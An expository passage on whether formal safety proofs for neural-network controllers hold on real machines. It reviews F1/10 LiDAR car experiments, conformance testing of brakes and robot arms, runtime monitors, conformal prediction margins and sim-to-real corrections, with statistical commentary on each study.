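With 21 rays, seven of the twelve networks passed. Verification of four others did not finish, and the tool crashed on the last one. As on Racetrack, the lack of a proof doesn't mean that a network is dangerous. With 41 rays, one network passed on 98 of its 100 slices, but verification of the other two was still running after 24 hours, so even the largest success is not strictly a complete proof. With 61 rays, Ivanov and colleagues could not verify either of the two networks they tried. They put the limit at around 40 rays, less than 4 per cent of a full scan.

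### Twelve networks in a hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but it also had reflective surfaces. When a laser ray bounces off one, the sensor detects no obstacle in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues therefore tested the 21-ray networks both with most of the reflective surfaces covered and with the hallway unaltered. They ran each network ten times in each condition, for 7 seconds per run.

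They had trained six of the networks with an algorithm called DDPG and six with its successor, TD3, which was designed to make training more stable. All the networks have two hidden layers.

| Algorithm | Units per layer | Network | Verification | Safe runs of 10, covered | Safe runs of 10, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 1 | Verified | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG | 64 | 2 | Verified | 9 | 2 |
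| DDPG | 64 | 3 | Not finished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 1 | Not finished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | Not finished | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG | 128 | 3 | Not finished | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | 1 | Verified | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | Verified | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | Verified | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | Verified | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | Verified | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 | Tool crashed | 9 | 9 |

A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. This requirement is weaker than the verified property, which a car passing 10 cm from a wall would violate.

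The two verified DDPG networks were safe in 18 of 20 runs with the surfaces covered, but in only 2 of 20 runs in the unmodified hallway. A third DDPG network of the same size could not be verified, but was safe in 8 of 10 runs in the unmodified hallway.

Ten runs per network is a small sample. If a network was safe in none of its ten runs, its true rate of safe runs could be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For nine safe runs out of ten, the interval is 55.5 to 99.7 per cent. The difference between 0 and 9 is too large to be chance, but the differences between 8, 9 and 10 could easily be. The test can show that a proof failed to carry over to the real hallway, but it can't establish that any of these networks is safe enough to use.

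### Did the proofs predict anything?

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was "strongly correlated with safe behavior" in conditions close to the model, but adding up the runs by algorithm and verification status leads to a different conclusion.

| Safe runs | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
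| TD3, not verified | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 per cent) and those without a proof in 45 of 50 (90 per cent). The verified networks mostly drove safely, as expected from their proofs, but having a proof did not correlate with safety in these runs.

The verified networks also crashed six times in this hallway, even though the model rules out crashes there. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes under these conditions to LiDAR faults that they couldn't completely eliminate.

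In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety far better than verification did. TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks in 22 of 60. The verified networks were safe in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 58 per cent for the others, but only because five of the seven verified networks came from TD3. Among the DDPG networks, the verified ones did much worse than the others, and among the TD3 networks there was no difference.

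Ivanov and colleagues make a better case for slice width as a predictor of safe driving. A network that can only be verified in thin slices probably reacts strongly to small changes in its input, which should also make it vulnerable to bad sensor readings. The five networks that passed with 0.5 cm slices were safe in 45 of 50 runs in the unmodified hallway, while the two that needed 0.2 cm slices, both trained with DDPG, nearly always crashed. However, the third DDPG network of the same size failed verification even with 0.1 cm slices, yet drove safely in 8 of 10 runs. All five networks that passed at 0.5 cm were also trained with TD3, so this experiment can't separate the effect of slice width from that of the algorithm.

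### Five missing rays

Ivanov and colleagues added reflections to the simulator to test whether they explained the crashes. After looking at the scans that had led to crashes, they simulated reflections by removing five of the 21 rays at random around the turn. A missing ray makes a wall look like an opening, just where the network has to time its steering.

| Network | Safe runs in simulation with missing rays | Safe runs in the unmodified hallway |
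|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, network 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, network 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, network 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, network 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The networks rank in much the same order in simulation as in the hallway. With only ten real runs per network, all four pairs of simulated and real figures are compatible. Even the largest discrepancy could be chance, since a network that is safe 24 per cent of the time would crash in all ten runs about 6 per cent of the time.

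This is good evidence that missing rays caused the crashes. It is weaker evidence that a simulator could have predicted them, because the researchers chose the fault after seeing it on the real car. Still, an engineer who knew that LiDAR has trouble with shiny surfaces could have run this test in advance. The test would have revealed the weakness in the first DDPG network, which had passed verification.

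The proof for that network may be correct, but it assumes that every reading is the true distance to a wall, and that assumption was false in the hallway. As with the backward slip on Frozen Lake, more computing time or thinner slices would not have helped, because the fault was not in the model. Neither training algorithm produced a network that could cope with the missing rays.

### Longer proofs with a perfect sensor

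The first improvements after 2019 were in speed and distance. In 2021, *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) cut the time to verify a 21-ray network on a single 0.5 cm slice from over 14 hours to 57 minutes. The tool describes the set of possible values at each layer of the network by a polynomial and an error margin. It then rotates the coordinates so that a box fits more tightly around the set, which slows the growth of the error. The benchmark still had 21 rays and no sensor faults.

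A proof that covers 7 seconds of driving also doesn't rule out a crash after that. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) removed the time limit by dividing the track into segments, each a straight or a left or right turn of 90 or 120 degrees. One network recognises the segment from the LiDAR readings, and others steer. The researchers proved that a car that starts any segment inside a small entry region gets through the segment safely and arrives in the entry region of the next. By induction, the car can drive any sequence of these segments without a crash. The proof also allows for mistakes by the network that recognises the segments.

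The entry region shows how much the guarantee depends on the model. As computed, the region is 8 cm wide, allows the heading to vary by about a third of a degree, and fixes the speed at 2.4 m/s, though the researchers enlarged it slightly for the proof. A real car that entered a turn half a degree off course could easily be outside it, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The turns alone required 4,000 calculations, totaling about four years of processing time. The study was done entirely in simulation.

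Watson and colleagues have since put a simulated version of the car on a grid, where it has eight possible headings and moves one cell per step. This lets them analyse perception as they did for TaxiNet, but it removes the continuous motion that made the 2019 study more realistic than a gridworld.

### Putting the faults into the model

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) kept the continuous motion and made the simulated sensor worse. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, they trained six new networks and simulated each one 50,000 times with three LiDAR models. The first LiDAR model was nearly perfect, the second dropped five random rays for the whole run, and the third was a generative network trained on readings from the real car.

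Cleaveland and colleagues measured how closely each network approached the walls, leaving out the worst 10 per cent of runs. With the nearly perfect LiDAR model, all six networks stayed 4 to 9 cm outside the forbidden zone beside the walls. With the LiDAR model learned from real data, all six went 5 to 12 cm into it. The network that did best with the nearly perfect model did worst with the learned one, and the network that had ranked fifth did best, so an engineer who relied on the nearly perfect model would have chosen the wrong network. Cleaveland and colleagues found "little correlation" between the rankings with the nearly perfect model and those with the faulty ones.

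Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, included the reflections in a proof. From 115 of the recorded runs, they trained a classifier that predicts which rays will go missing at each position and heading. They also trained a "denoiser", a small network that repairs the scan before it reaches the steering network. They then proved that one of the 2019 TD3 networks, together with the denoiser, steers the car safely through the turn from anywhere in the original 20 cm strip. The proof took 8,236 calculations of about three hours each.

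Unlike the earlier proofs, this one addresses the fault that caused the crashes. But it covers only the reflections that the classifier predicts, and the classifier got only 87 per cent of the recorded scans entirely right. Larger classifiers were more accurate, but Verisig can handle only small ones. Waite and colleagues also compared the steering commands for real and modelled scans. The average difference was small, but occasionally it was the full 30 degrees between hard left and hard right. They had too little data to set any aside for testing, and they left a trial on the real car for future work. The network they chose had already been safe in 9 of 10 runs in the unmodified hallway, without a denoiser.

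Their paper also simplifies the 2019 result by describing all four of the older networks it uses as verified, although the original study lists two of them as unfinished.

For cameras, the equivalent of a LiDAR model is a network that generates images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* for an F1/10 car that follows a lane through a miniature city. They fine-tuned the network on 400 labelled photographs, and it produces greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. For each of 2,000 random starting states, they tried to prove that the car stays in its lane for every image the network can generate. A statistical bound then extends the result to other starting states, but even if all 2,000 pass, it guarantees only a 97 per cent probability that the car stays in its lane, at 95 per cent confidence (calculated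 here from their formula).

The guarantee assumes that the generator can closely match any image the real camera might take, much as a lidar guarantee assumes that no ray goes missing. The 400 photographs are weak evidence for the camera assumption. Ma and colleagues report rewards and probability bounds for the car, but not how often it left its lane.

### Recent tests on robots

Two studies from 2026 report safety figures from physical robots. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot drove around obstacles in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. It succeeded in 90.0 per cent of 500 real trials, compared with 98.3 per cent in simulation. Its safety rate was 99.2 per cent in the laboratory and 99.1 per cent in simulation.

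If the safety rate is a share of trials, four of the 500 were unsafe, which puts the true rate of unsafe trials between about 0.2 and 2 per cent, a far more precise estimate than ten runs can give. The researchers attribute the drop in success to sensor noise and delays, so the robot faced some conditions that the simulator lacked. But a laboratory that matches the simulation is more like the hallway with its surfaces covered than the unmodified hallway. The result is good evidence that this controller is safe in this room, but not that verification made the difference. Testing that would require driving unverified controllers just as often.

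*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) compares a Stretch 2 robot navigating indoors with and without a verified shield. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of 18 runs either way, but it collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without the shield and in none with it. The shield replaced the robot's chosen action in 7.8 per cent of steps.

These percentages correspond to five collisions without the shield and none with it. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so the shield probably helped, but the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 18 per cent. The researchers conclude that the safety guarantees still hold on the real robot as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated. The F1/10 results suggest that this condition needs to be broader, because a well-calibrated LiDAR can still miss a shiny wall.

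A yes-or-no verdict may also be the wrong thing to compare with real driving. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) alternate between training a controller and using statistical model checking to enlarge the region of states in which it is safe. They report that the size of this region indicates how good a controller is before deployment. This resembles judging the 2019 networks by the width of their slices, but here the region grows as part of the training.

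## Ways of tying a model to the machine

A sound abstraction connects a grid to equations of motion by including every behavior the equations allow. Connecting the equations to a physical machine is harder, because nobody has a complete description of the machine to compare them with, so engineers have to rely on measurements. They can measure in advance how wrong the model tends to be, or check during operation whether it still fits the machine.

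### Widening the model to contain the recordings

Conformance testing applies the idea of sound abstraction to recorded behaviour. The model predicts a range of values for each moment instead of a single value, and engineers widen the ranges until they contain every measurement. If the widened model never reaches a dangerous state and the machine always stays within the ranges, the machine never reaches one either.

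Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this with a car brake on a test bench. They fitted equations for pressure, friction and braking torque to the recordings, then added an unknown error to each of six terms. They used linear programming to find the smallest error limits that made the model's predicted ranges contain all the measurements.

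The recordings covered eight stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h, with cold, hot, wet and corroded brakes. The ranges fitted to six of the stops also contained the other two. This was an easy test, because both of those stops were dry and the six used for fitting included the wet and corroded ones.

The method comes with a statistical guarantee. A new run stays within the ranges with an average probability of at least

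1 − p/(n + 1),

where p is the number of fitted limits and n the number of recorded runs. The new run has to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that it could just as well have been any of them. With six limits and six runs, the guaranteed probability is only 1/7. A guarantee of 99 per cent would take 599 runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee requires far more data, including stops at different pressures.

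They also doubled a gain in the pressure controller, as a late software update might. The pressure then rose faster and, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, left the old ranges. They widened the ranges to include the new run, but one run can't support a useful guarantee for the modified brake.

For machines with many parts, they prove that engineers can fit a model to each part separately and then connect the models. The combined model gives wider ranges than one fitted to the whole machine at once, as happened with a brake whose hydraulics and friction were modeled separately.

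Larger data sets give much better guarantees. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) calculate that 500 runs of a simulated pendulum with five limits guarantee at least 95 per cent coverage, with a confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Raising the coverage to 98 per cent takes about 1,160 runs. They also fitted ranges to 200 short windows of recordings from a KUKA industrial robot arm, each window lasting five time steps of a tenth of a second. These ranges contained about 98 per cent of unseen windows.

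That is a good result for a real machine, but the windows for fitting and testing came from the same 34 trajectories, so the result is weak evidence about new movements. A 2 per cent miss rate would also mean misses in about 140 half-second windows per hour of operation.

Ranges for separate moments are enough to prove that the arm never enters a forbidden area, but not that it follows rules about sequences, such as stopping within a second of an alarm, because the ranges may combine moments from different runs. A stricter form of conformance requires the model to reproduce each recorded run as a whole. In the experiments this made the ranges hardly any larger, so there is little reason to use the weaker form when the rules involve timing.

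Recordings of the machine cannot prove either form of conformance. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), engineers can check conformance only for the samples they have, not prove it in general.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

A runtime monitor checks the model against the current run. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) designed the standard example, ModelPlex, to derive these checks automatically from a safety proof. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes the central test as whether the change between two sensor samples is consistent with the model. If it isn't, a fallback such as stopping takes over.

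Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank to explain the method. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x, and the controller sets the flow at least once every ε seconds. The proof holds for a net inflow of at most (m − x)/ε.

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and ε is 4 seconds, so the limit is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller requests 0.8, the monitor rejects the command before the valve opens. If the controller requests 0.5 but the tank gains 3 litres in the next 4 seconds instead of 2, the monitor detects the deviation only after the tank has overflowed. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) makes the same distinction between bad commands, which a monitor can discard in time, and physical deviations, which it can detect only from their effects.

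As long as every check passes, the safety proof applies to the run. After a failed check, the fallback is provably safe only if someone has established a limit on how far the machine can depart from the model. Without such a limit, Mitsch and Platzer promise only a best effort.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested a monitor on a small wheeled robot that drove towards an obstacle at up to 25 cm/s (*Verified Controller Executables from Verified CPS Models*). The distance sensor was off by up to 3 cm, and a control cycle took up to 0.22 seconds, in which the robot could travel 5.5 cm. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from it, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. In simulation, they also tried an obstacle that moved against the robot. The monitor detected that the motion no longer fitted the model, but their plot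 marks some runs as collisions caused by the environment.

A monitor also depends on the machine's sensors. Suppose a robot drives towards a glass door and its laser measures the distance to a wall behind the glass. The reading falls as the model predicts, so every check passes until the robot hits the door.

If the model fits badly, the monitor raises the alarm constantly. Prebet and colleagues had to relax their monitor for this reason, so it checked only whether the car was in a state that the proof covered. A full monitor could have detected the misleading "brake" action on the simulated highway.

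*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measured how often a verified model fits Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in two simulators and divided the recordings into stretches that each led to a target point. The table gives the percentage of stretches with each outcome, at tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s.

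| | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted the model and reached the target | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Fitted the model but missed the target | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Did not fit the model at the start | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Stopped fitting later but reached the target | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Stopped fitting later and missed the target | 5.7 | 10.3 |

Every stretch that passed the checks for fitting the model reached its target. But the proof didn't apply to about one stretch in six in the simple simulator and more than one in five in the detailed one. With a position tolerance of 5 cm, the share that fitted and reached the target fell to 63.9 and 43.7 per cent respectively. These percentages leave out seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one, which produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Ishii checked the recordings after the drives, without a fallback, and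 did not test a real car, where the fit may be worse still.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes predictive monitors, which forecast violations to gain time. The forecasts come from another model, so they need their own error margin.

### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction calculates such a margin. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to apply it to autonomous systems. An engineer records K runs and notes the prediction error in each, for example the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position. After sorting the errors from smallest to largest, the engineer takes the one at place

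⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. The error in the next run stays within this margin with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The method works because the new run's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking if all the runs are exchangeable. With 99 past runs, the new error has a 1 per cent chance of being the largest of the 100. The largest past error is therefore a 99 per cent margin, and a margin at that level requires at least 99 past runs. The method makes no assumption about the prediction model, which may be a neural network, or about the shape of the error distribution.

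The engineer has to use the largest error of the whole run, because if each of 70 decisions has its own 99 per cent margin, the chance that all 70 margins hold could be as low as 30 per cent.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of past runs, and some sets are milder than usual by chance. With 99 runs, about one set in seven gives a margin that covers less than 98 per cent of future runs (an original calculation).

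This variation was large in a test by Lützow and colleagues on a simulated quadcopter. They compared their own method, which fits the ranges to all 200 runs, with two methods that set some runs aside for conformal calibration. In all 50 repetitions, their method covered at least 90 per cent of unseen runs, while the other two fell below that in up to 12 and up to 16 repetitions. But those two used only 12 runs for calibration, the fewest that could match the average guarantee, so the test is better evidence against small calibration sets than against conformal prediction.

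Adding a margin can also make the calibration runs unrepresentative. If the margin keeps the controller further from walls, the controller drives in different places from those in the runs, and its errors may differ too. The engineer then has to record new runs with the new controller.

### An error budget

This made-up example combines a proof with such a margin. A small car drives at up to 2.5 m/s. According to the model, it is at least 0.5 m from every obstacle at each check, and the checks are 0.1 seconds apart. In 99 calibration runs, the car was never more than 0.2 m from its modelled position.

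| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Clearance in the model | 0.50 m |
| Position error | −0.20 m |
| Motion between checks, 2.5 m/s × 0.1 s | −0.25 m |
| Remaining clearance | 0.05 m |

An unmodelled delay of 0.02 seconds would use up the remaining 5 cm, as would a speed of 3 m/s. If the model treats the car as a point, half the car's width must also be subtracted from that distance, and the proof no longer rules out a collision.

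Checking twice as often would increase the remaining clearance to 0.175 m. The same figure holds without extra checks because the proof also covers the next check. The car must be back at a safe distance by then, so it can get at most 0.125 m closer in between.

The proof is certain, but the 0.2 m limit holds with only 99 per cent probability per run, so the guarantee for the real car can't exceed 99 per cent. Over 100 independent runs, the chance that the limit holds every time is about 37 per cent. Exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because the car may be far from any obstacle, but the proof no longer rules one out. If the limit on the delay also holds with 99 per cent probability, the guarantee for a single run drops to 98 per cent.

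### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Engineers can also measure the sim-to-real gap by running the machine and the simulator in the same situations. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) adds disturbances to the simulator that are as large as the measured gap, then tests the controller from random starting points. The worst result gives a statistical bound. After 299 runs, for example, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of further runs would be worse.

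The researchers developed and verified controllers only in simulation, then tried them on the small robots of the Robotarium, a robotics testbed, and on a four-legged robot. All the hardware runs they report succeeded. But the bound applies to the widened simulator, and it extends to the robots only if the measured gap is large enough.

A few real runs can correct an estimate of a robot's success rate based on many simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) starts with the average simulated result and adds the average difference between real and simulated results, measured on pairs of matching real and simulated runs.

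Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. In a further 100 pairs, each consisting of a simulated run and a matching real one, only the simulated robot succeeds in five pairs and only the real one succeeds in one. The real success rate in these pairs is therefore 4 percentage points lower than the simulated rate, which corrects the estimate to 86 per cent. By the usual normal approximation, its 95 per cent interval extends about 5 points to either side, compared with 7 points for 100 real runs alone. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without a simulator would take about 180 real runs.

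The saving depends on the simulator failing in the same situations as the robot. If their failures were unrelated, the interval would widen to 9 points, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a more cautious calculation without the normal approximation. It computes one interval for the correction and another for the simulated average, then adds them. It assigns about nine tenths of the accepted error probability to the correction, which rests on far fewer runs.

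These methods are better suited to estimating success rates than the rates of rare accidents. Suppose a robot can crash for a reason the simulator doesn't model. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, engineers would need about 30,000 pairs of simulated and real runs without such a crash.

### Scoring recorded runs without a model

If no trustworthy model exists, engineers can still check recorded runs against written rules. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) does this for controllers whose inner workings a regulator can't inspect. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about timing. For example, a simulated racing car must return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it. Each run gets a score for each rule, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it,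 with worse violations scoring lower.

They scored 100 runs in Mario Kart, increased the penalties for the violations they found, retrained the controller and scored 100 more. The share of runs that satisfied the track rule rose from 8 to 99 per cent, but the worst score was −19 both times. The success rate alone would not show that the one remaining violation was as bad as the worst earlier one. With one violation in 100 runs, the true violation rate could still be about 5 per cent.

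Sakano and colleagues then applied the method to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. In simulation, the share of runs without long, sharp turns rose from 9 to 36 per cent. The abstract reports a 27 per cent improvement on the real robot, but that figure matches the simulated gain, and the section on the real robot gives no success rate. That section describes a smoother path after retraining, although the robot still turned more often than in simulation. The reported average gain of 43.8 percentage points over six rules should be 39.5, because it includes the gain for sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27.

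Scoring needs no model that could be wrong, and it applies the same rules to recordings from a simulator and from a machine. But it covers only the runs that took place. Without a model, engineers can't prove anything about a starting point that nobody tried, or work out whether a better controller could have avoided a violation. Sakano and colleagues say that their method doesn't address coverage or rare events.

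### Conditions that nobody recorded

More recordings don't help if they all come from the same conditions. The brake data came from one disk and one pad, always at the same pressure, so even thousands of such stops would not support a guarantee for a worn pad. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantees in their robot-arm study don't hold under changed operating conditions.

In the F1/10 experiment, if the runs with the reflective surfaces covered are treated as one sample, the crash rate under those conditions was below about 16 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Without the covers, it was 37 per cent. More runs with the covers on would have made the first estimate more precise but no closer to the crash rate without them.

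A runtime monitor can respond to a new condition because it checks the current motion instead of relying on old recordings. But the fallback has to work in that condition too. If a car slides on ice, the monitor may detect at once that the car isn't slowing down as the model predicts, but emergency braking may still not stop it in time.

Engineers can also restrict a machine to the conditions they have recorded and let it operate only while its sensors confirm that those conditions hold. This is practical for brake temperature, which a sensor can measure. It is much harder for a shiny wall, because the LiDAR that would have to detect the wall misses it.
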